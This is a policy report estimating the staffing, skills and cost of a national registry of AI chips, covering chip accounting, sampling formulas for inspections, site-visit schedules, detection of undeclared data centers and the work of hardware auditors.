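# Staffing, skills and cost of a national compute registry

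## What a compute registry does and what makes it credible

A national compute registry is a government record of the AI chips in a country, where they are and who holds them, backed by checks that the record is true. Its supporters want it to help enforce export controls, above all the US limits on selling advanced chips to China, and to let states check each other's conduct if they ever sign an agreement on AI. No government appears to have published a full staffing plan for such a registry, so its headcount, skills and budget have to be estimated part by part. These estimates depend heavily on the registry's purpose, because producing accounts that a rival state would trust costs much more than running an office that files company reports.

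An AI chip here means a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. A data center is a building or campus that supplies many computers with power, cooling and network links. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts and usually shares a server with seven others, and a large AI data center holds tens of thousands of them. A technician could carry one out in a backpack, and it doesn't emit the kind of radiation that makes nuclear material detectable. Removing several thousand chips is harder to hide, because it leaves empty racks and lowers the electricity bill.

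This report uses two invented states to keep its numbers concrete: a small host with 200,000 AI chips at 8 sites, and a large host with 2 million chips at 60 sites.

### The entry and the events that change it

Each registry entry describes one chip. It gives an identifier (normally the serial number), the model, the site, the owner, the operator and the date of the last change. Owner and operator need separate fields because they are often different companies. For example, an entry might show that an H100 with a given serial number is in hall 2 of a named site, that a leasing firm owns it, and that a cloud provider has run it since 3 March.

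The holder must report five events that change a chip's entry. An import opens the entry, a sale changes the owner, often while the chip stays in its rack, and a move changes the site. The other two, failure and destruction, take the chip out of use. These give a dishonest holder the best opportunity to hide a diversion, because inspectors don't examine chips that have been written off as scrap. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), an early proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would have owners report whenever they resell, destroy or lose a chip. It also estimated that about 5 percent of Nvidia's older A100 chips fail each year under heavy data-center use. At that rate the small host would log 10,000 failures a year, and someone who diverted 1,000 chips and reported them as failures would raise the total by only a tenth. A careful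 registry therefore keeps a failed chip listed until the vendor confirms its return or an official sees it destroyed.

### The nuclear template

The closest working model for a compute registry comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons requires each government to run a state system of accounting and control (SSAC). This is a national authority, backed by rules, that accounts for the country's nuclear material and reports to the IAEA.

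Three parties share the work of accounting for nuclear material. Operators of reactors and fuel plants record what arrives, what leaves and what they use up, and periodically take a physical inventory. The national authority collects and checks these records and regularly reports changes to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then compare the operators' records with the state's reports and take their own measurements.

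The arithmetic is that of any warehouse:

closing book stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − destroyed

Suppose one of the small host's sites starts the year with 25,000 chips, receives 3,000, ships out 1,200 and destroys 800. Its records should show 26,000 at the end of the year. If a count finds 25,940, then 60 chips are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal in a nuclear plant, because nobody can weigh every gram of powder or liquid exactly, so inspectors have to judge whether the gap is bigger than the measurement error. Chips can be counted exactly, so once clerks have traced the mislabeled parts and the units away for repair, the acceptable gap is zero. Chip accounts are therefore simpler than nuclear ones, but they leave less room for bookkeeping errors, because staff have to trace every missing serial number.

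Chips have no outside inspectorate. The nearest equivalent is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. It sends officers abroad to check whether buyers are using controlled goods as they promised. According to CNAS, BIS made about 1,000 such checks in 2021, across every kind of controlled good. BIS answers to the exporting government, so it differs from an inspectorate that the host state has agreed to by treaty.

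### Four tests of credibility

A registry is credible if its record is complete and correct, its checkers are independent of the operators, and false entries have consequences.

*Completeness* means that every AI chip in the country is in the record. The IAEA learned how much this matters after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons program that had run outside the accounts Iraq had declared. Random inspection alone does not solve the problem, because officials in the CNAS scheme draw chip identifiers from the registry and so can never select an unregistered chip. Smugglers do not register their chips, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China through smugglers.

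To find missing entries, staff need evidence that does not come from the chips' holders, such as vendors' sales records, customs data and electricity use. Sales records are the most promising because so few companies sell the chips. In a 2024 report on chip registration, the research organization Convergence Analysis put Nvidia and AMD's combined market share above 95 percent and concluded that the US government could work with only two or three vendors. It also noted that most other designers keep their chips and rent out access to them. A registry built from sales records alone would miss those chips.

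*Correctness* means that each entry matches a real chip in the stated place. The direct way to test this is an item check, in which an inspector examines one selected chip to confirm its identity and condition, usually during a site visit that includes many such checks. The timing of visits also matters. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique of the main US bill on the subject, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which would let a holder tidy up before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection does not depend on it, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

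Cheaper substitutes prove less. CNAS suggested that owners could mail the selected chip to a US government office at short notice. This would show that the owner can produce the chip by the deadline, but not that it was at its registered address, and it works only if the deadline is too short for anyone to bring the chip back from China. Software can also estimate a chip's position by timing signals between it and servers at known locations, since a signal in optical fiber travels only about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but it would not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore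 from one across the strait in Malaysia, and it could not distinguish neighboring buildings.

*Independence* depends partly on who pays the checkers. A company's signed statement about its own chips is not independent, and tracking software run by the vendor is only partly independent, because the vendor wants to keep selling to the customer it is watching. Better hiring rules cannot remove a second problem, which is that many governments court data-center investment or own a share of it. A foreign government may therefore see their inspectors as biased, even if the inspectors are independent of the operators.

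*Consequences* give the holder a reason to avoid discrepancies. In the CNAS scheme, an owner who failed to produce a chip, or sent one with signs of tampering, could face an investigation, a visit to its premises or a temporary ban on buying more. A host state can add fines or close the site. Host states can face penalties too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns countries that tolerate evasion of US chip rules that the US may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. The rule's opening summary mentions no exemption for countries that keep good records, but a host that could show where its chips are could at least answer an accusation of evasion.

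### Three levels of ambition

A government does not have to aim at all four tests, and most of the cost turns on how far it goes.

| Level | What the staff do | How it fares on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filing office | Receive reports, chase late ones, maintain the database | Can penalize missing filings; otherwise takes holders at their word |
| Auditing registry | Also visit sites, check selected chips, and compare filings with sales, customs and power data | Can pass all four in the eyes of its own government |
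| Treaty-grade registry | Also close the accounts on a fixed schedule, document checks so that outsiders can repeat them, and receive foreign inspectors | Can pass all four in the eyes of other states |

A filing office's workload depends little on the size of the country, because a database handles 2 million rows about as easily as 200,000 and the number of companies that file grows far more slowly than the number of chips. Its weakness is that it cannot tell an honest holder from a careful liar. That may be acceptable for some purposes, for instance if the government mainly wants to know how much computing power the country hosts.

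Once a registry audits operators, its staffing needs depend on the number and location of sites, because inspectors have to travel to them, whether there are 8 or 60. The inspectors must know enough about servers to find a given chip and recognize a swapped label. The office also needs analysts who can compare an operator's filings with a power bill, and lawyers who can defend a penalty when the operator contests it.

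The extra cost of a treaty-grade registry is harder to estimate, because the added work goes into persuading outsiders. Staff must escort foreign inspectors, show them enough to convince them without revealing operators' trade secrets, and keep evidence in a form that a hostile examiner could check years later. Savings elsewhere would offset some of this cost, since the IAEA considers the quality of a national system when it plans its own inspections, and a chip inspectorate would presumably do the same. Starting with a simpler registry and upgrading later also adds cost, because a state that has run a filing office for five years has no verified starting inventory of chips, and its first audit would have to be close to a full count.

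### From export enforcement to treaty accounts

The compute registry began as a tool for the exporting country. In 2023, BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. CNAS proposed that BIS collect this data as a condition of export licenses it would normally grant, much as it already did for certain high-performance computers, and then inspect a random sample. CNAS wanted 90 percent confidence of detecting the diversion of 10,000 or more chips in six months, and estimated that a full program would cost $10–12 million a year. It also suggested that the US encourage nine other governments, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, to check end users themselves. This is the paper's closest recommendation to a registry run by a host state.

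Convergence Analysis extended the design in 2024 by having vendors register chips at manufacture and holders report each later transfer. It expected registration to be easy, because few vendors are involved, and transfer reporting to be hard. The US had precedents for making American companies report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for sales between two foreign companies. To cover those sales, it would have to stretch the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which it uses to claim control over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to resent this. It also warned that BIS might lack the money to enforce the policy at all. A registry run by the host state avoids the legal problem, since any government can require reports from companies on its own soil, but the host then pays for it.

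Treaty proposals raised the standard of proof. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement under which states would gather their AI chips into declared facilities open to monitoring. The agreement would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fill two ordinary servers. A registry serving it would have to cover university labs and small firms as well as the big sites, and small holders are expensive to visit for the number of chips they have. By November 2026 Rehman, who favors a treaty to pause AI development, was arguing that the US should make its planned record of exported chips mandatory, partly because treaty verifiers could use it later. Such a list would be a useful outside check on a host's accounts, but it could not replace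 them because it would omit chips that the host makes or buys elsewhere.

### Duties in force in December 2026

None of the US duties in force at the start of December 2026 amounts to a national registry. The main ones come from a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the US are exempt if the shipment is reported, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report it. This reporting duty covers only one class of buyer in five countries. The same rule ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the US had never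 enforced.

The rule also covers remote use. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of chip speed. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips, or 3 percent of an average site in the small host. Data centers that were already selling such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. A record of where chips are and who holds them would be little help in enforcing this part of the rule, because a restricted customer can use the chips from abroad without moving them. A host that wanted to police remote use would also need customer records and staff able to read them.

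The Chip Security Act would come closer to a registry, but it is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one lawmakers needed to attach the act and two other bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Passage therefore looks likely, though the final text was still to come.

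Staffing would depend on which method the Commerce Department chose. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for inspections of facilities, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. Inspections would need field inspectors, location signals would need engineers, and company statements would need little more than a filing office. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but he concedes that they put nothing in writing.

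The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, would give the department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips and to write the rule on reporting suspected diversion. If the defense bill keeps those deadlines, the duties might not bind anyone until late 2027. The committee's version would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip.

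Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the US to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. This is a condition of doing business with Nvidia and has no legal force of its own. Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date.

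Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand to report their energy and water use. These filings contain no chip serial numbers, but they identify each site and how much electricity it draws, so a European registry could use them to look for data centers missing from its own list.

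## Measuring the workload: chips, sites and inspections

Outsiders know the locations of only a small share of the world's AI chips. The best public estimate, in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), puts the stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company but had identified the facilities for only about 15 percent of the total, or roughly 3 million chips. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

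A host state could not use these figures as its registry's opening inventory, because Epoch AI does not estimate which country the chips are in. Epoch AI also relies mainly on vendors' revenue, and vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The count can therefore include a chip weeks or months before it is installed. The opening inventory would have to cover warehouses and assembly plants as well as data centers.

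It is also unclear whether the 20.2 million figure counts physical chips. Epoch AI usually measures compute in H100-equivalents, which count a chip by its speed relative to an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the total in that unit in January, and 20.2 million looks like a later figure from the same series. The number of physical chips, which registry staff have to find and label, is probably different.

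At face value, the small host's 200,000 chips would be about 1 percent of the world's stock and the large host's 2 million about 10 percent. Two million is high for almost any real country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the US had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China 15 percent. If chips followed the same split, all other countries together would hold about 2 million. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers only 10–20 percent of global capacity and ends in early 2025. Still, most governments planning a registry should look at the small host first.

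The same number of chips can be housed at one site or spread across many. In March 2025 a single site, xAI's Colossus, held 200,000 chips, as many as the small host has in total. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system of 2030 will have 2 million, as many as the large host. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At that rate, an average site needs about 38 MW in the small host, where it has 25,000 chips, and 50 MW in the large host, where it has about 33,000.

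### The reporting threshold

A registry needs a size threshold below which owners don't have to report their holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. These figures include data centers of every kind, and the count above 10 MW is probably too low. Even so, lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW seems to multiply the number of sites by between 8 and 90.

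Published proposals differ by almost as much. Koopmanschap and Barten list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's threshold of 16 H100s and two higher ones. *A Narrow Path* would license computing clusters starting at 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would license them starting at 10^18, or about 1,000.

To estimate how this affects a registry's workload, suppose that the hosts' 8 and 60 sites are the only places with more than 1,000 chips. Suppose also that another 1 percent of chips sit in university labs and small firms, in clusters averaging 50 chips, and that every holder files one monthly return listing all its changes.

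| | Sites | Returns a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small host, threshold of 1,000 chips | 8 | 96 |
| Small host, with the small clusters | 48 | 576 |
| Large host, threshold of 1,000 chips | 60 | 720 |
| Large host, with the small clusters | 460 | 5,520 |

In the large host, the lower threshold adds 1 percent to the chips but multiplies the sites and returns by nearly eight. The extra returns are manageable, since software can check most of them, but visiting 400 more addresses would be harder. A sensible compromise is to require small holders to file but visit only a random few each year. The risk is limited as long as small holders together have few chips. Someone collecting 10,000 chips from clusters of 50 would have to empty 200 of them, half of all the small clusters in the country. CNAS set the same condition when it suggested that inspectors skip purchases of 8 or fewer chips while that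 part of the market stays small.

Thresholds on single transactions are easier to abuse than thresholds on total holdings. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) proposes that companies notify BIS of any foreign transfer of more than 100 controlled items. These items include computers as well as loose components. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, a company could move 800 chips without notice and repeat this the next week. The paper also warns that smugglers can combine many small orders into a large cluster later. A national registry can avoid much of this problem by adding up everything a company and its affiliates hold.

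### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Suppose the registry lists S chips, and N of them have secretly left for an undeclared place. An inspector who picks one entry at random and asks to see the chip has a chance of N/S of picking a missing one. The chance of picking a chip that is where it should be is 1 − N/S, and the chance that this happens n times in a row is (1 − N/S)^n. For the checks to find the diversion with probability p, that last figure must fall to 1 − p. Solving for n gives the number of item checks:

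n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the CNAS example, S is 1 million, N is 10,000 and p is 90 percent. One chip in 100 is missing, so n is ln(0.1) divided by ln(0.99), or −2.303 divided by −0.01005, which is about 230 checks. CNAS wanted this assurance for any six-month period, so the program needs about 460 checks a year.

When the missing share is small, the sample size needed for a 90 percent chance of detection is approximately 2.3 divided by that share. The numerator rises to 3.0 for 95 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent, so going from 90 to 99 percent doubles the work. The table applies the formula to the two hosts at 90 percent.

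| Diversion to catch | Checks per half-year, small host | Checks per half-year, large host |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 45 | 460 |
| 2,400 chips | 190 | 1,920 |
| 1,000 chips | 460 | 4,600 |

The sample size is 460 in both cases because 10,000 chips out of 2 million and 1,000 out of 200,000 are both 0.5 percent. The required sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the national stock. A small host can limit itself to 45 checks only if it accepts losing 10,000 chips, as many as a large host but a twentieth of its own stock.

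The size of loss to tolerate is a policy choice, but the smuggling record suggests that 10,000 chips is too high for a small host. CNAS chose that figure because a large AI cluster needs many thousands of chips. Grunewald and Fist have since estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Individual cases were much smaller. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and an Indian pharmaceutical company reportedly passed nearly 9,000 AI chips to Russia over six months. In either host, a program designed to detect a loss of 10,000 chips would have about a 42 percent chance of detecting a loss of 2,400 within half a year. The better target for the small host is 1,000 chips, which requires 460 checks. The large host would need 4,600 checks to meet the same target, so it could more realistically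 start with 460 checks and a target of 10,000 chips.

If the large host's stock doubles and the tolerated loss stays at 10,000 chips, the sample doubles too. Faster chips also increase the sample if the tolerated loss is measured in computing power. About 4,350 chips as fast as the TPUv7 have the computing power of 10,000 H100s, and detecting the loss of that many among 2 million such chips would require about 1,060 checks per half-year.

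Sampling to find out what chips have been doing is much more demanding. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, published a longer version of the formula several months before CNAS, for inspectors who want to catch a forbidden training run. An inspector has to find a chip that took part in the run and whose log recorded it. A moderately large run might use only a few hundred chips, so the samples have to be large. Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere in a world stock of 10 million future chips would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. A registry needs far fewer checks if it only has to show that chips are where their owners say they are.

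At these sample sizes, checking the chips takes little labor. Shavit assumed, without measuring it, that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central place, and used that rate to arrive at 232 inspectors. CNAS also assumed that owners would send in their chips, and allowed under ten minutes of staff time for each. At either rate, 460 checks per half-year, or 920 a year, would take one person less than a year. Getting inspectors into the building and finding the right machines takes more time, so the number of visits will affect the staffing estimate more than the number of chips.

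### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every chip as equally likely to go missing. CNAS noted that this is unrealistic and suggested concentrating checks on riskier buyers. If the large host were sure that any diversion would come from a particular fifth of its stock, it could sample only those 400,000 chips and catch a loss of 10,000 with 91 checks instead of 460. But those 91 checks would miss any diversion from the rest of the stock. A registry can use risk scores to add checks, but it should keep some random sampling everywhere.

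Splitting the sample by company creates another weakness. Shavit warned that several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared project. Suppose ten companies each hold 200,000 of the large host's chips, and each diverts 1,000. An inspector who audits one company with 45 checks, enough to catch a loss of 10,000 there, has only a 20 percent chance of finding a missing chip. If all ten companies get 45 checks each, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 90 percent. A national registry should therefore treat the country's chips as one pool and have someone compare results across companies.

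Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the formula treats each pick as independent, as if the inspector could draw the same chip twice, which slightly overstates the sample size needed. For the small host, sampling without repeats would save less than one check in 460.

The timing of the samples matters more. If inspectors did all their checks for the half-year in January, a chip that left in February would go unnoticed until July. CNAS proposed drawing a new sample every two weeks, which would mean about 35 chips each time at the large host. Even then, a holder could claim that a selected chip had just left for another site. Baker proposes requiring data centers and stores to keep each chip for a minimum time before shipping it on, so that every chip on the list can be inspected somewhere.

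Above all, the formula assumes that inspectors will recognize every fake chip they check. If they recognize only some, the missing share in the formula has to shrink in proportion. In the CNAS example, if inspectors spot half of the fakes they check, the formula should use 5,000 missing chips instead of 10,000, which doubles the sample from 230 to 460. If they spot one in ten, they need about 2,300 checks.

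This correction works only if each check has an independent chance of catching a fake. A good fake may fool every inspector who uses the same method, in which case repeating the check won't help. Such fakes are a practical concern. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants in the Super Micro prosecution prepared dummy servers for a US inspector. A registry would catch more of these fakes with a better test, such as switching the machine on and reading its serial number electronically, than by repeating a weak one.

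A check can also fail after the inspection. In May 2026, the Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that BIS had not documented its process for end-use checks or written detailed procedures for them. Inspectors had also not submitted their evidence to supervisors for review. The findings concern controlled goods in general and don't show how often BIS missed a diversion. They do suggest that a planner should not assume perfect detection, and should include time for someone else to review the evidence from each inspection.

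### Why a published inspection rate does not carry over

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. The estimate assumes that auditors visit sites with more chips more often. Scaled by the number of chips, it gives the small host 14 inspections a month and the large host 140.

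Grunewald and Aarne wanted to detect the loss of any one chip. This is a much stricter target than the one CNAS set, which assumed 10,000 missing chips and required noticing the absence of only one. Checking individual chips could not meet the stricter target at anything like their rate of seventy inspections a month, or 420 in half a year, because a 95 percent chance of examining one particular chip among a million requires examining 950,000. The figures make sense if an inspection is a visit to a whole site and if auditors who visit the right site will notice that a chip is gone. The second condition is demanding, because the inspection Grunewald describes is a count of servers followed by a closer look at a small number of them.

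On that reading, the number of visits depends on the number of sites and only indirectly on the number of chips. If auditors chose among equal sites at random, 420 visits in six months would give each site a 95 percent chance of a visit if there were about 140 sites per million chips, or roughly 7,100 chips per site. The small host has 40 sites per million chips and the large host has 30. At the IAPS rate, scaled to each host, auditors would visit each small-host site 21 times a year and each large-host site 28 times. That would be excessive, because a single round of 8 visits in the small host or 60 in the large host reaches every declared site.

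Random visits have the advantage that operators can't predict them, but they take many more inspector days. To give every site a 95 percent chance of a visit in half a year, the small host would need 23 random visits and the large host 179, because inspectors would return to some sites several times before reaching others. A fixed round covers all the sites with about a third of the effort.

### A schedule of site visits

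A workable schedule is four visits a year to each site in the small host and two in the large one. That makes 32 visits a year for the small host and 120 for the large one. These counts cover routine visits to declared sites. They exclude return visits after a discrepancy and visits to the sample of small holders.

Nuclear practice suggests that these frequencies are reasonable. Baker reports about 2,900 IAEA inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and about 700 facilities under safeguards, most of which have a full physical inventory once a year. That averages about four inspections per facility a year, the same rate as in the small host and twice the rate in the large one. The rate varies a lot between types of facility, however, and nobody has shown that a data center needs the same attention as a fuel plant.

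The small host gets more frequent visits because each of its sites matters more. One site holds an eighth of the country's chips, and its operator could lose 1,000 of them without leaving an obvious gap. In the large host, an average site holds a sixtieth of the stock, and the target is 10,000 chips. Dividing the 460 item checks per half-year among the visits gives about 29 per visit in the small host and 8 in the large one.

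Spreading the checks over all sites also protects against diversion from a single site. If an average site in the large host lost 10,000 chips, or 30 percent of its stock, 8 random checks there would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors would also probably notice the empty racks, unless the operator had filled them with dummies. If the 10,000 chips instead came in small numbers from all 60 sites, each visit would probably find nothing, but the 480 checks across the country would still have a 91 percent chance of finding a missing chip.

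Checking chips picked from the registry can only reveal missing ones, so Baker also proposes that inspectors count the chips in a server room, pick some out and look for them in the declared accounts. This would catch an operator who keeps unregistered chips among the registered ones. It could miss chips that the operator moves to another room during the visit, so Baker suggests posting inspectors at the exits. Such precautions require more people per visit but not more visits.

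If the large host's two visits a year are exactly six months apart, operators know when to expect them. If inspectors choose a random date in each half-year, they might come in early January and not again until late December, which gives a dishonest operator almost a year between inspections. Quarterly visits would limit the longest gap to about six months, but the host would need another 120 visits. It could instead rely on other evidence between visits, as Avellar (2026) argues in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Avellar regards on-site inspection as effective but too labor-intensive for routine use, and would first check location signals from the chips, then use video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

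That argument is strongest for BIS, whose small staff has to cover buyers worldwide. According to Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods, and one officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A host state can list all its sites and reach them by domestic travel, so 32 or even 120 routine visits are feasible. Location signals can still help it decide where to go between rounds. They are of little use for chips in a warehouse or in transit because, as Avellar notes, the method works only on chips that are already running.

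### Sites that nobody declared

Doubling the number of scheduled visits would not help find a data center that was never on the list. Such a site can be detected by its size, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can in practice detect sites down to about 10 MW. They equate this with 10,000 H100s, although at Colossus's power consumption per chip it would be closer to 6,700. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A facility a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

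Electricity use also becomes less revealing as clusters get smaller. A constant load of 10 MW is visible to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. A 1 MW load could also be a large hospital or a cold store, and at 100 kW a cluster is one of millions of similar commercial customers in the US alone. An owner who generates electricity on site may not appear in the utility's records.

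The 10 MW threshold is approximate. It rests mainly on one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the test didn't cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They also warn that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is trying to hide them.

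A government searching its own territory has better tools than a foreign observer. It can order utilities to hand over load data, fly over any building, and compare construction permits with customs records. These powers should let it find sites smaller than 10 MW, though no published test shows how much smaller. They don't help a treaty partner who suspects the government itself, because the partner would have to rely on satellites, informants and whatever its own intelligence agencies could find.

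A host could also spread its hidden chips across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would need only 1 to 1.5 MW apiece, and together they would hold as many chips as the diversion that the large host's program is designed to catch. Linking the sites into one cluster would reduce performance somewhat, but they could serve customers separately without that loss.

Experience with nuclear safeguards suggests that the best leads come from outside the inspectorate. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. For a compute registry, the equivalents are tips from employees, foreign governments and chip vendors. Following them up takes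 analysts who can narrow a list of suspicious buildings to a few addresses, and inspectors with the legal right to enter unregistered buildings.

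## Hardware auditors and power-metering engineers

Most of a registry's field staff are hardware auditors, who visit data centers and stores to check that the declared chips are there. A smaller group of power-metering engineers maintains instruments that show, between visits, whether a site's electricity use is still consistent with the chips it declared.

### A site visit from start to finish

An average site in the small host holds 25,000 chips and gets four visits a year. If the chips are H100s in eight-chip servers, with four servers to a rack, the site has about 3,100 servers in 780 racks. During a visit, a team of auditors works through seven steps.

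| Step | Main skills | Who already does similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the operator's records with the registry | Matching lists, spotting altered documents | Stock and customs auditors |
| Count racks and servers | Reading floor plans, recognizing server models | Data center technicians |
| Draw a random sample | Following a sampling procedure exactly | Financial auditors, quality inspectors |
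| Read chip identifiers | Opening servers safely, using management software | Server repair technicians |
| Test that chips are genuine and working | Linux administration, hardware security | System administrators, hardware test engineers |
| Check spares and returns | Tracing shipments and warranty claims | Warehouse auditors |
| Write up discrepancies | Preserving evidence, clear writing | Compliance inspectors |

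Few people have all these skills, so a team should have one records auditor and two hardware technicians. Grunewald suggests large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and manufacturers could supply export auditors. Accounting firms are best at auditing records, while inspection companies are best at physical checks. Manufacturers know the hardware best, but they may be checking their own customers.

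The auditors start with the paperwork. Before the visit they download the site's registry entries, and on arrival they ask for the operator's own asset list, invoices, shipping notes and repair tickets. They also ask the operator not to move any chips until they leave, because staff could otherwise move chips between halls so that they are counted twice. Software can match two lists of 25,000 serial numbers in seconds, but it is harder to decide whether 40 unmatched numbers are typing errors, late reports or missing chips. Records kept for other purposes can help, because a company that has secretly sold 500 chips has little reason to keep paying for their insurance and support contracts.

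Two auditors then walk the halls, counting the racks and servers and checking the layout against the floor plan, much as IAEA inspectors verify the layout of nuclear facilities in Baker's account. At 30 seconds a rack, this takes about six and a half hours. The count can reveal empty racks or a row that isn't on the plan, but a full rack is weak evidence that the servers are real, because an empty server case looks the same from the aisle.

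The team then draws a random sample, which is 29 chips at this site. It should generate the random numbers only after the count, when the operator can no longer move working chips into the chosen slots. Auditors also need the discipline to insist on the chips they drew. If one is in a customer's locked cage and the auditor accepts the machine next to it, the operator has in effect chosen the sample.

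The serial number printed on an H100 is hard to read in an eight-chip server because the chip sits under a large heat sink. Auditors can scan the server's label, read the chips' serial numbers through its management software, and open only a few servers to check that the printed numbers match the electronic ones. CNAS priced a high-resolution camera for spotting tampering and a plug-in scanner at only $10,000 together. But its estimate of under ten minutes per chip assumed the chip was already on the inspector's desk. In a working data center, the operator has to move a customer's job to another machine and later restart the server, so 30 minutes is a safer allowance.

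Operators already go through this interruption whenever a chip fails, though they may still object to it for an audit. At the 5 percent failure rate that CNAS estimated, this site would replace 1,250 chips a year, while the auditors would examine 116.

### Telling real chips from dummies

The Super Micro prosecution shows why auditors need to do more than read labels. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and one of the three people charged, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

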